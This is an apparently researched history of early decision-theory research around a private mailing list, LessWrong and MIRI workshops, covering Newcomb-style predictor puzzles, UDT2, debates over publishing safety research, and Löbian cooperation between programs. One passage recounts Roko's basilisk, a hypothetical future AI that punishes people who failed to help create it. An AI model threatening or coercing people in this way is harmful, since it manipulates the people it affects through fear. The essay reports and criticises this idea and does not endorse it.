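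*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) made the importance of that second objection clearer by comparing two cases. Both use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. In each case, the agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

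Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic. The agent can prove that the predictor will prove it takes one box if and only if it does take one box, so from the agent's point of view its choice and the forecast are linked. It finds no proof that any action yields $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It therefore takes one box, which is full.

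If the two systems are swapped, the predictor uses ZFC but searches only proofs up to a fixed length, so the agent can check the whole search in Peano arithmetic. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, and again takes both. The predictor has a short proof that the agent will take both, so it leaves the box empty. The problem arises because the agent has more time but the predictor has stronger axioms. One commenter on the 2015 post argued that an agent with no reason to trust the predictor's logic may be right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing, but cannot prove that it would yield $1,000,000.

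Slepnev's post also had a slower effect. LessWrong's index lists seven later posts on the problem by six authors. Nesov wrote one within about a year, and the others came roughly four or more years after Slepnev's. Few of the six could have taken up the problem if it had stayed in the list's archive. A private list also could not have reached one reader of the 2011 post, who wrote that Slepnev's decision theory posts were the reason they had stayed on LessWrong, although they could not extend the mathematics and had never commented on one before.

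### UDT2 and its slow release

Slepnev wrote in the same post that Dai had a tentative new theory solving the problem, but joked that the margin and his own brain were too small to contain it. The theory was evidently UDT2, which Dai had sent to the list on 25 January 2011.

Dai started from the two players with unequal time. He thought that A should rewrite itself as a new program, K, instead of choosing directly between cooperating and defecting. K simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. B can then simulate A without gaining a reason to defect, because if B proves that A will become K, it can also prove that A will defect unless B becomes K too.

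To make an agent reason this way, Dai changed two parts of the theory. UDT2 would compare programs that the agent could turn itself into, rather than policies as in UDT1.1, and would count the time spent deciding as a consequence of the decision. The component that estimates mathematical facts would run continuously, and the agent would interrupt it at intervals. At each interruption, the agent would estimate what would follow from becoming each possible program now, and would become the one with the highest expected value. One option would always be to keep thinking until the next interruption.

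Dai believed that this solved Drescher's problem and his own two puzzles, but left out the details unless someone asked for them. This might work because an agent that accounts for the resources it uses in deliberation could commit itself to taking one box before it simulates the predictor. Dai also thought UDT2 could handle the game with two numbered copies, where his original theory had failed, without a special instruction to ignore the input. But he said the exact formulation was not yet clear, and it still needed the missing mathematical component.

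Timelines traces the idea's first public appearances to Slepnev's notes from a MIRI workshop, posted on 15 September 2013, and a LessWrong comment by Dai on 15 January 2014. Dai reposted the original message much later, by June 2019, explaining that he sometimes wanted to refer to it but could not link to a private list. By then he was no longer very happy with the theory.

| Result | Sent to the list | Earliest known public version | Delay |
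|---|---|---|---|
| Agent simulates predictor | April 2010 | May 2011 | 13 months |
| The idea of UDT2 | January 2011 | September 2013 | nearly 32 months |
| Dai's full message on UDT2 | January 2011 | by June 2019 | about 8 years |
| Dai's two other puzzles | April 2010 | by June 2019 | about 9 years |

Muehlhauser had put a journal's longest delay at two years. Drescher's problem reached outsiders within that time, but UDT2 took much longer, even without the peer review or polished write-up that a journal would have required. When the UDT2 message was reposted, a reader had to ask who "Gary" was.

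### Whether secrecy made people repeat work

In November 2016 Dai commented on a proposal on MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Timelines quotes him calling it the "obvious" next step for updateless decision theory and saying that he had suggested something similar on the private list in 2011 and that others had made similar proposals.

The dates make this weaker evidence than it looks that researchers were repeating work they could not see. The forum opened in November 2014, so whoever made the proposal could have read both Slepnev's notes and Dai's comment. Dai did not say who the others were, when they wrote or whether they belonged to the list. If the step was as obvious as he thought, several people would probably have taken it anyway.

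People also repeated work that was already public. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quoted Drescher's problem from Slepnev's 2011 post and then reconstructed a case much like the one in the post's second half. When Slepnev pointed this out, the author admitted they had somehow skipped that half. An idea in workshop notes or a comment thread, as UDT2 was in 2013 and 2014, may be nearly as hard to find as one in a private archive.

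The comments of May 2011 are better evidence. One reader argued that Drescher's problem was badly posed, because a predictor should be able to examine only an agent's strategy and not the decision theory that chose it. Nesov had taken almost the same position on the list in April 2010, and Dai had answered with his two puzzles. Another reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than some limit would earn it only $1,000. This is close to the idea behind UDT2, that an agent should take into account the disadvantage of thinking too long. Dai had written that idea down four months earlier on the list, where outsiders could not read it.

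The loss in each case was small, a comment or two. But both readers had reached, on their own, questions that the list's members were working on, and they might have got further if they had seen the existing answers.

### What members gained

The surviving messages suggest that members valued skipping the preliminaries. Dai wrote about UDT1.1 and its mathematical component without explaining either, and could leave out a solution because anyone who needed it would ask. He also presented UDT2 as a "starting intuition" with its central procedure unfinished. On LessWrong he would probably have had to explain the earlier theories again and answer people who disliked the premises.

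Public writing could also create this kind of audience. In *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4*, a LessWrong commenter who was almost certainly Dai credited Yudkowsky's public essays on reasoning with creating a community that could follow his own decision theory. He said that before then he had got his ideas across to perhaps one or two people, despite having his own highly active mailing list. Members of the private list had acquired much of their shared background in public.

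Researchers were also free to be wrong outside the list. Dai had published the first version of his theory with two large pieces missing, and Nesov discussed the faults of ambient decision theory on LessWrong. Public replies could also be as fast as private ones. Dai replied to Nesov within about a day, but Drescher had answered Yudkowsky's public outline just as quickly in August 2009.

The strongest argument for the list is therefore that it saved a few experts from explaining themselves repeatedly. That was useful in April 2010, when one exchange produced two good puzzles, but much less so once weeks passed between messages. The commenter who described that lull wanted to move the discussion to a separate section of LessWrong. They expected the average standard to fall but the number of good contributions to rise, with readers' votes bringing the best to the top. They also found email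 harder to follow than threaded comments, though they saw some advantage in discussing decision theory on a site the institute did not run.

### Kosoy's open group

In May 2014 Kosoy announced on LessWrong that she had started a Google group for technical research on Friendly AI. Her post, *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*, invited anyone interested, including people from MIRI and its workshops. The suggested topics included decision theory, reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, and the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for a system that needs to trust its successors.

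A reader asked why this would be better than talking on LessWrong. Kosoy answered that there had been little such discussion there recently, and that technical posts could get lost among everything else, which might discourage people from writing them. She thought some potential contributors did not read LessWrong at all. She also said at least five readers seemed to think technical discussion did not belong on the site. Someone objected that she was reading too much into the voting.

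Nesov then told Kosoy that the decision theory list already covered similar topics. He said it was dormant, but he wasn't sure that starting a new group was better than reviving it. Kosoy replied that she had not known the list existed and that perhaps it needed more publicity. She also wanted a wider scope than decision theory, from choosing an AI's goals to keeping it stable when its hardware fails.

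The list could have used someone like Kosoy, who was already interested in its subject and later developed a substantial research programme of her own. She would not have found it by reading LessWrong casually, since members mentioned it only occasionally, and she could not have judged from outside whether it was worth joining. When another commenter asked whether open discussion might help a hobbyist build a dangerous AI, she said she had considered the risk and thought the field's need for more researchers was one reason to accept it.

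Her complaint about LessWrong was not unusual. When MIRI opened its own forum that November, the *Welcome!* post said that Friendly AI research had never been entirely on topic at LessWrong.

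## The argument over whether to publish, 2010 to 2012

In 2012, Dai and Nesov, both members of the private list, argued on LessWrong about whether open discussion might help a hobbyist build a dangerous AI. By then Yudkowsky had tried to remove one idea from the site entirely, for a different reason. A reader raised the hobbyist question again with Kosoy in 2014.

### The deleted post of July 2010

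On 23 July 2010 a contributor writing as Roko published a LessWrong post that applied the new decision theories to future AI. In those theories, two agents can influence each other even if they never meet, because each can predict what the other would do. Roko suggested that a future AI, even a benevolent one, might have reason to punish people who had known it was possible and had not done all they could to bring it about. The threat could affect only people who had thought of it, so on Roko's reasoning the post endangered its own readers.

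Yudkowsky rebuked Roko in the comments, deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the subject from the site for several years. Roko removed his other posts. Copies of the deleted post circulated elsewhere, and people began to call the idea "Roko's basilisk", after a mythical reptile that kills anyone who looks at it. When someone on LessWrong later defended the deletion as correct, a critic replied that the post had spread widely, fascinated people and damaged the reputation of both the site and the institute, and asked how anyone could judge the decision except by its results.

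Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that he had never believed Roko's argument. He said he had been shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would harm its readers would post it on the public internet. He also said it had been a mistake not to tell people clearly, while he was shouting at Roko, that he thought the argument was wrong.

The episode has little bearing on whether safety research speeds up dangerous AI, because Yudkowsky was not trying to keep a technical result from AI developers. But it shows how badly deletion works on an open forum, where people read an idea before a moderator sees it. The ban also kept objections off the site, such as that an AI gains nothing by carrying out the punishment once it exists, and that it has no reason to threaten people who ignore such threats. Someone who heard about the idea elsewhere would have had trouble finding an answer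 on LessWrong.

### Dai's case against open research

Early in 2012 Muehlhauser began *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of LessWrong posts on strategy. One of the questions he listed was which open problems were safe to discuss. One reader thought a list of forbidden subjects sounded like a bad idea because it would draw attention to them, but couldn't think of an alternative.

One suggestion in the same thread was that a Friendly AI project could resemble Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, where eminent scholars work without teaching duties. Dai asked how such a place would keep secrets. Muehlhauser answered that its staff could work only on relatively safe problems. His example was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

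Dai doubted that anyone could separate the safe problems from the others, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a problem is safe and hard to stop once research has momentum. He had become worried about decision theory and was having trouble stopping his own work on it. He also saw the problems as connected. Working out what people would want requires defining a preference, which leads to decision theory and then to reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, so a researcher who starts on the safe problem will become curious about the rest. The first recruits might be discreet, but their publications would attract others who were less careful or who wanted an academic reputation. Nuclear physicists had met a similar difficulty in 1939, when some of them tried to withhold results on fission.

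In another thread from about the same time, Dai said he had largely given up working on decision theory because he thought it was as useful to people building unfriendly AI as to those building friendly AI. He thought some kinds of dangerous AI might not work at all unless their designers got decision theory roughly right. For example, he saw reasons to think that a machine based on AIXI would fail because its decision theory was wrong, and the people trying to build practical versions did not seem to have noticed. A published correction would help them whether or not they cared about safety.

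The only topics in Friendly AI that still looked safe to him were ethics and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress. He conceded that an organisation couldn't speed up either one just by spending more.

Nesov questioned how much difference a few people's silence would make, since they were a tiny share of those who might advance dangerous AI. Dai replied that they were a large share of those trying to get decision theory right for AI, so their choices might matter more than Nesov thought. Nesov also mentioned the middle course of continuing the work without discussing the results. Dai answered that this would lose much of the work's benefit, and that secrets are so hard to keep that even private research might do more harm than good.

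A participant, probably Dai, made a less dramatic forecast in a discussion about publishing updateless decision theory as an academic paper. They expected academics either to ignore the theory or to adopt it without the concern about risk that had motivated it. Somebody might then try it on their own AI to see if it did anything interesting.

### Waiting for whole brain emulation

Dai proposed pausing the research until people had become more intelligent through technology, or until whole brain emulation arrived. Emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software. But if it became clear that AI designed from scratch was much easier than emulation or enhancement, he thought there would be no choice but to work on Friendly AI directly.

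Many people in this circle thought that emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. In a 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon reported that the vast majority of workshop participants informally polled at the institute's 2009 conference held this view. One reason she gave was that people already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could choose suitable candidates for copying and design institutions to govern them. Another was that emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier for them to watch over later, less human-like systems.

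Another LessWrong participant pointed out that the designers of an ordinary AI can trade safety for speed, whereas an emulation that works at all will have motives fairly close to those of the person it copies. Sceptics replied that the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation might first let somebody build an AI that borrowed the brain's methods without copying any particular person, and that such an AI would not have a human's motives. One commenter found the discussion surreal and wanted to see the best case for emulation coming first.

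Participants at a strategy workshop after the institute's 2011 conference had discussed whether to push for emulation. Their best guess was that humanity should not, mainly because doing so would bring all forms of machine superintelligence closer. Dai asked whether the same reasoning applied to speeding up AI from scratch, and Muehlhauser agreed that it did. The two still disagreed about whether anyone could advance the safe parts of AI research without advancing the rest. Dai suspected that this would be easier in emulation, though he said he knew less about that field.

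### Nesov's case for an open phase

Nesov agreed that an open project would be a bad idea near the "endgame", when somebody was about to build the AI. But in 2012 he described the state of the theory as "nil". He thought an open effort could develop it faster, and that a closed project would probably never get started without one.

He thought early openness would help a later closed project in two ways. Researchers could find out when they understood the problem well enough to know what the closed team should do. They would also develop enough theory to persuade "young Conways", mathematicians of John Conway's quality, to join it. He preferred to put off the decision while the delay did little harm, because the right moment to stop would be easier to recognise later.

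Dai first objected that Nesov had assumed there would be an endgame. People might decide never to let unenhanced humans attempt Friendly AI, and then an open phase would have prepared for a project that nobody should start. Even if such a project went ahead, he thought open research would have to stop well before it began. By then the field would have researchers with careers and interests of their own. How early to stop would depend largely on the size of this community and how much influence the institute had over it.

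The objection is strong, because Nesov's plan needed the open community to be large enough to attract excellent mathematicians but still willing to stop sharing its work publicly when asked. But Dai's alternative required a few people to abandon their main subject for decades while others kept building AI.

### Where the odds of success matter

Nesov distinguished the risk of disaster within a given number of years from the risk of never succeeding. Publishing safety research might make a dangerous AI arrive sooner. If disaster was very likely anyway, that would mostly change when it happened, whereas even a small increase in the chance of a friendly AI would be permanent. From memory, he put the chance of never solving the problem at about 95% if people worked on it before emulation arrived and 97% if they did not.

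A simple model shows how the two risks can move in opposite directions. Suppose that each year there is a chance u that someone builds a dangerous AI and a smaller chance f that someone builds a friendly one, and that whichever comes first settles the matter. The chance that the friendly one comes first is

f / (u + f).

Nesov gave no yearly figures, so this example assumes that f is 0.1% without open research. For an eventual success rate of 3%, u must then be about 3.23%. The example also assumes that open research raises u by a fifth, to 3.88%, and roughly doubles f, to 0.204%.

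| | Without open research | With open research |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI comes first, within ten years | 28% | 32% |
| Friendly AI never comes first | 97% | 95% |

The next decade becomes more dangerous, but the long-run odds improve. In this model, open research is worthwhile whenever it raises f by a larger proportion than it raises u.

The model leaves out what Dai was waiting for, a change in the odds once emulation arrived. Let s be the chance of a good outcome if the world gets that far. If open research adds g to the chance of success beforehand, and takes d off the chance of reaching emulation safely, it is worthwhile only when

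g > d × s.

Suppose g is two percentage points. Research then does net harm if it lowers the chance of reaching emulation by more than four points when s is 50%, or by more than forty points when s is 5%.

Nesov guessed that this was where they differed. He accepted that a group in control of emulation could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem, compared with perhaps 50 to 80 years before emulation. But emulation would speed up everyone else too, including people building dangerous AI, and he saw only a tiny chance that the careful group would win that race. Dai thought it would at least be a fairer race. He argued that Friendly AI was so much harder than unfriendly AI that its researchers would need a huge advantage to win before emulation, whereas a small lead might be enough to control emulation. The winners would then have little reason to hurry. Nesov answered that they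 might hurry out of "natural stupidity", and that a well-developed theory could help persuade them to wait.

Both men were more pessimistic than the participants in the 2011 workshop, who put the chance of a good outcome at about 14% if AI from scratch came first. If success before emulation is likely, the case for open research is stronger, but so is the case for avoiding anything that might spoil that success. Low odds can also support either side. Dai thought a tiny chance of success made the benefits of open work negligible, while Nesov said he wanted to increase the chance, however small it was.

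In a public question session in 2015, Soares gave Dai an answer similar to Nesov's. He saw few routes to a good outcome and thought the default path would almost always end in unfriendly AI. If he was right, hastening that path would do less harm than it seemed.

In the thread under Dai's post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), a participant who was probably Christiano tried to quantify the disagreement. He would tentatively support a measure that brought serious safety work forward twice as much as it brought AI forward, and he thought the benefit was clear at ten times as much. He had once accepted a ratio of 1.1, until a colleague persuaded him to raise the threshold. He said Dai seemed to reject any ratio.

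Dai replied that safety methods depend on the design of the AI, so researchers can't finish them ahead of time. After every advance, careful groups would have to stop and adapt their methods while careless ones went ahead, and because software is easy to copy, even a short delay could put the careful groups at a serious disadvantage. He asked for a plausible future in which starting safety work sooner would be enough. His argument applies beyond decision theory. If careless groups win regardless of what careful groups know, publishing safety research has little value, even if it doesn't help the careless ones.

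### The plan for a small closed team

Muehlhauser told Dai that he, Yudkowsky and many others accepted Dai's points about the dangers of open work. He said Yudkowsky seemed "pretty set on only doing a basement-style FAI team", a small group working in private. Muehlhauser was still looking for alternatives and said elsewhere in the thread that he was not committed to putting nine researchers in a basement.

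Dai found this hard to reconcile with the institute's actions. It had taken on research associates who were free to publish, and it was encouraging outsiders to work on lists of open problems. He asked why, if its leaders already knew how hard open research was to stop, nobody had mentioned this when they discussed publishing papers on updateless decision theory. He added that he had only stated the argument explicitly and in general terms himself the day before. Muehlhauser replied that open work had benefits as well as costs, and left the details to later posts in his series.

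The two policies would have been consistent if the institute had followed Nesov's plan of open research first and a closed team later, but Muehlhauser did not commit to that plan. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with first drafts on Facebook. MIRI did not make privacy its default for new research until 2018.

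Dai recalled years later that Yudkowsky had another reason for holding back timeless decision theory. It was partly a test, and he dropped hints to see who could work the theory out. He also had people at the institute try, but none came very close before Dai posted his own theory. Dai had not connected his interests in decision theory and AI safety until he saw those hints. The test identified a strong researcher, but only because some of the hints were on a public blog where someone outside the institute could read them.

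A closed team also has fewer people to find its mistakes. In the 2013 thread, Dai told Yudkowsky that he was less afraid that the team would fail to solve a philosophical problem than that it would solve one incorrectly and believe it had succeeded. He argued that no proof or experiment can confirm most philosophical answers, so people gain confidence in them only slowly, by trying and failing to find faults. He had already published objections to Yudkowsky's views on ethics and personal identity. Yudkowsky considered disagreement among academic philosophers weak evidence against him, because their methods were so unlike his own. Dai's point applies to any small team, but especially to one whose critics can't read its work.

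### What Dai worked on instead

Dai's subjects changed over time, according to the list of his posts kept by Timelines. In 2009 and early 2010 he often wrote about decision theory and probability. He posted *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* in July 2011. In 2012 he asked how anyone could ensure that a Friendly AI team would be "sane enough" and whether people should work on computer security instead. By the end of that year he was writing about the foundations of ethics, and he posted *Normativity and Meta-Philosophy* in April 2013.

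Fear of helping dangerous AI can't fully explain the change, which began well before Dai made that argument explicit. The private list had also grown quiet by May 2011, so he may have had fewer people to discuss decision theory with. He didn't stop completely, either. On 21 March 2012 he posted a problem about bargaining between agents that are uncertain about mathematics, and that June he published a list of open problems in the theory of prediction behind AIXI. When a reader noticed that he was due to attend a MIRI workshop and asked whether he was worried about throwing fuel on the fire, Dai replied that he was human and had conflicting motives, including curiosity about where the participants would take decision theory.

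### Later versions of the argument

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) made the case for secrecy with two imaginary researchers. Dr. Good discovers the basic principles of AI but delays building a superintelligence until he has finished testing and safety work. If he publishes what he knows, Dr. Amoral can download it and build one at once, so the most careless person determines how soon a superintelligence exists. This example is easier to accept than Dai's because Dr. Good has almost everything he needs to build the machine, whereas a theorem about an idealised agent is much further from a working system.

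After capable chatbots appeared, another LessWrong writer extended the argument to nearly all AI research. The writer said that work meant to make AI safe usually helps the people making it more powerful, who greatly outnumber those working on safety, so researchers should share ideas only in private with trusted colleagues. The writer admitted that no system for this existed and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves until one did, or to think about something else.

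One critic replied that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking under "paranoid secrecy". They also asked who would decide which researchers deserved trust, and whether Alan Turing and Charles Babbage should have kept quiet too. Another reader thought the writer had overestimated how easily an idea speeds up AI, because developers already ignore most of the many suggestions they have and don't know which ones work. A third agreed, but said that someone who had found and tested a cheap way to improve training should think twice before publishing it. They also warned that researchers too frightened to examine their own ideas may keep overestimating how powerful those ideas are.

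These replies count against the fear that a few posts on decision theory would help someone build a dangerous AI. So does Dai's observation, years later, that the leading AI companies seldom mention decision theory in public and show little interest in updateless decision theory, although another participant told him that some of their safety staff still discuss decision theory in private. Systems trained on large amounts of data had become powerful without anyone first solving the problems that Dai had thought might be too dangerous to solve in public.

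## MIRI's invitation-only workshops, 2012 to 2014

Between November 2012 and May 2014, MIRI held seven invitation-only workshops on the mathematics of Friendly AI, six in Berkeley and one in Oxford. Most lasted about a week, but the second lasted three weeks. The first had four participants and the largest had thirteen, few enough for everyone to work on the same problem.

### How the workshops ran

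The counts below come from the attendance lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops*. A newcomer is someone who had not been to an earlier workshop in the series.

| Dates | Participants | Newcomers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | 4 | 4 | How a system can trust its successors |
| 3–24 April 2013 | 12 | 8 | Trust in successors, cooperation between programs |
| 8–14 July 2013 | 8 | 3 | Trust in successors, probabilities for mathematical statements |
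| 7–13 September 2013 | 11 | 8 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 (Oxford) | 11 | 6 | Agents that reason about themselves, probabilistic logic |
| 14–20 December 2013 | 13 | 6 | Trust in successors, probabilistic logic |
| 3–11 May 2014 | 9 | 0 | Various |

Thirty-five people filled the 68 places at the seven workshops. Fifteen of them came more than once and accounted for 48 places. Yudkowsky attended all seven, and Christiano and Fallenstein attended five each. MIRI brought in new people every time until May 2014, when everyone present had attended before.

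Muehlhauser and two colleagues organised the workshops and approached technical people who might want to come. MIRI set the general subject, but participants had some say in what they worked on. The first workshop focused on an idea Christiano brought. The September 2013 group spent part of its week looking for "well-posed problems" in decision theory. That group included Dai, Drescher and Slepnev, three members of the private decision theory list.

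MIRI's lists give each person's university or employer, not how they found the subject, so they don't show how many came from LessWrong. At least eight of the 35 had written there before their first workshop. Yudkowsky, Dai, Drescher and Slepnev had discussed decision theory on the site since 2009 or 2010. LaVictoire had posted a series comparing decision theories in 2012, and Fallenstein had described the problem of trusting successors and a possible way around it. Abram Demski and, judging by the unusual first name, Nisan Stiennon commented there on one of MIRI's drafts in March 2013. The real number is probably much higher, because many people on LessWrong used pseudonyms.

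Participants published some results quickly and others hardly at all. Slepnev posted his notes on UDT2 two days after the September workshop ended. The July workshop's main result concerned an ideal reasoner that learns which mathematical statements are true. Some statements are checkable claims about every number, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes." Others are claims that for every number there is a further number with some checkable property, such as "there is always a larger pair of primes two apart." The group proved that a reasoner which becomes certain of every true statement of the simpler kind can end up giving zero probability to true statements of the more complicated kind. Demski discussed this result briefly in a blog post. MIRI kept adding workshops to its page until at least July 2018, but the entries for April, July and September 2013 still described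 results as being written up. Outsiders could not tell whether the results were still being written up or MIRI had neglected to update the entries.

### Programs that read each other's code

The April 2013 workshop's best-known result grew out of a puzzle that had been on LessWrong since the summer of 2010. In the prisoner's dilemma, two exact copies of a program can safely cooperate, because each can check that the other has the same code. But this fails if a single character differs, and two independent designers would never write identical programs. Yudkowsky had proposed the more flexible strategy of cooperating if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Nobody had shown how to turn this into a program that worked with anything except a copy of itself.

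Slepnev (2010), in *AI cooperation in practice*, described how two programs could use proofs to cooperate. Each program reads both programs' code and searches all proofs up to some enormous length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the two programs will make the same move, and defects otherwise. Slepnev thought that two such programs would cooperate even if they used different systems of logic, but he had been studying the subject for only four days and asked readers to check his argument.

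One reader asked whether the lengths of the intermediate proofs stayed below the programs' limit, and Slepnev admitted he had only a rough argument. The same reader couldn't see how to turn a standard lemma about self-reference into the code that the proof needed. Slepnev explained how, and conceded that he had conflated two related ideas. A third participant went through the steps and thought they were all right. At Nesov's request, Slepnev copied the proofs to the site's wiki.

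There was a lot of confusion during the checking. One commenter repeatedly misapplied theorems of Gödel and Tarski, until a graduate student in mathematics advised him to take a logic course. Another participant noticed that readers were voting up mistaken criticisms and giving correct replies little credit. The votes mostly changed after he complained.

Slepnev (2012), in *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, restated the problem as a game in which each player submits a program that takes the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". The simplest such program, FairBot, cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

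FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, so when it plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look possible. Löb's theorem determines which one happens. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy", and write □P for "P is provable".

1. Suppose □P. FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. Therefore □P → P.
2. Step 1 relies only on FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove □P → P as well.
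3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □P → P also proves P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Each copy finds it and cooperates.

Both copies would defect only if there were no proof of P, and step 3 rules that out. The argument requires a search long enough to reach the proof, so Slepnev set a very large limit. One reader estimated that a brute-force search could cover proofs of length 50 on a home computer and about 500 on a computer the size of the universe. Slepnev guessed that the proof would need a length of about 10,000.

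Two versions of FairBot cooperate even if two people wrote them independently and their code differs. Let A mean that the first version cooperates and B that the second does. The system can prove □B → A and □A → B from the two programs. If "A and B" is provable, then so is each half, and both programs cooperate. So the system proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

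FairBot is also hard to exploit. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because it would need a proof of something false. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could gain more by defecting.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gave a general treatment of programs that make decisions this way. It used provability logic, a branch of logic with a basic symbol for "is provable", which lets researchers work out how two programs will behave without searching through actual proofs. The paper also described PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes this test, but a program that always cooperates fails it, so PrudentBot defects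 against that program and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

The paper's six authors all attended the April workshop, where participants improved on earlier work by LaVictoire. A post on the result appeared on LessWrong on 7 June 2013, about six weeks after the workshop ended, and the paper followed in January 2014. Slepnev was not an author and did not attend a workshop until September. The workshop produced its result quickly, but its participants started from a problem that people on LessWrong had been posing, correcting and simplifying for nearly three years. They also had three weeks together, while LessWrong's contributors mostly worked in their spare time.

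Researchers still study games of this kind. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament in which many entrants used a much cruder method. Their programs looked for a string of text that meant "I will cooperate with you" and cooperated if they found it. He doubted this made sense on reflection, but thought simple tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can't analyze its opponent much.

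### A system that can almost describe its own truth

Participants in the November 2012 workshop worked on the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for a self-modifying AI. A consistent mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true, although it can prove this about some weaker systems. If an AI requires a proof that its successor's reasoning is sound, then under the obvious design it can only build a successor that uses a weaker mathematical system than its own. The same limit would apply to that successor, so the system would get weaker with each generation.

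A closely related obstacle is Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true", so G would be true if and only if it was not true.

Christiano proposed letting the system assign probabilities to its sentences. This doesn't remove the paradox by itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gave the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you assign it 29%, it is true and you should have assigned it 100%. If you assign it 30%, it is false and you should have assigned it 0%.

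The escape is to let the system know its own probabilities to any degree of precision short of perfect. Write P(φ) for the probability that the system assigns to a sentence φ, and P('φ') for the same number as the system describes it in its own language. Christiano required that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

A system that assigns exactly 30% to Yudkowsky's sentence must therefore be certain that this probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it need not be certain that it is exactly 30%. It can assign a 30% chance to the number being slightly under 30% and a 70% chance to it not being under. Since the sentence is true only if the number is under 30%, the sentence's probability is 30%, as the system assigned.

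The draft used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that this works for every sentence at once. For any assignment of probabilities, there is a set of assignments that would describe it correctly in the sense above. Under suitable conditions, the theorem guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, which means that it describes itself correctly. The proof gives no way to calculate such an assignment, so nobody could build an AI from it.

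According to Yudkowsky, the four participants spent the week proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea could not work. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that might work. A later commenter, evidently one of the four, remembered the discovery as coming on the last day, when only Christiano and Herreshoff still had the energy to come into the office.

### What readers found in the draft

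Outsiders saw the result about four months later, in March 2013, when Yudkowsky announced the draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, on LessWrong and asked for feedback there. Christiano kept revising the draft at the same web address.

One reader soon pointed out that the main theorem was trivial as written. It applied only to sentences in the original language, which could not mention the system's probabilities, so assigning every sentence a probability of 0 or 1 could satisfy it. The reader was right, because the theorem's statement lacked the mark that distinguished the extended language from the original. The proof covered the extended language, where using only zeros and ones fails. If G means "G has a probability below 50%", then giving G a probability of 0 makes it true, and giving it 1 makes it false. A participant in the discussion said that everyone else seemed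 to have missed the mistake. A revised draft dated 26 March was online while people were still commenting.

Other readers worried that Christiano's rule worked in only one direction. It guaranteed that the system would believe true statements about its own probabilities, but the system might believe false ones too. Demski, evidently one of these readers, compared the rule with older theories of truth that count too many sentences as true. The answer was that a nearly matching rule in the other direction follows from the first. If the system gives any nonzero probability to "P('φ') lies between a and b, inclusive", then P(φ) does lie in that range. Demski accepted this after some discussion, and a fuller explanation was promised for later versions.

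A harder case was a sentence G equivalent to "G has a probability strictly between −1 and 1". The system must give G a probability of 1, which makes G false. The reply was that the system can be wrong about itself by an infinitely small amount. The same thread also revealed that the system is certain of each instance of Christiano's rule but gives the general rule, which covers all sentences at once, a probability of zero. This is awkward for an AI that needs to trust its successor in general and not one statement at a time.

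Drescher congratulated the workshop's participants and then described a problem with using the result in decision theory. An agent must choose between A, which pays 10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if G is true, and B, which pays 5. G is the sentence "G has a probability below 10%", so the system gives it a probability of 10%. At that probability, A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent should take it.

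But an agent that uses updateless decision theory evaluates A by asking what would be true if it chose A. Suppose it is already certain that it will choose B. Christiano's rule barely restricts what the agent believes about a choice it is certain not to make. It may believe that G would probably be true if it chose A, which makes A look worth less than 5. It then chooses B, as it expected. This is a more elaborate version of the program that takes the $5 bill.

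Another participant had already hit a similar problem and saw no easy fix. An agent could calculate the payoff of each action directly, without first supposing that it had chosen that action. But two such agents would settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its move alone. In the prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection, the result these researchers were trying to avoid. Drescher's objection stood, though it applied to using the theorem in a decision theory, not to the theorem itself. Yudkowsky had already warned in his announcement that nobody had yet shown whether the result would let an AI trust its successor.

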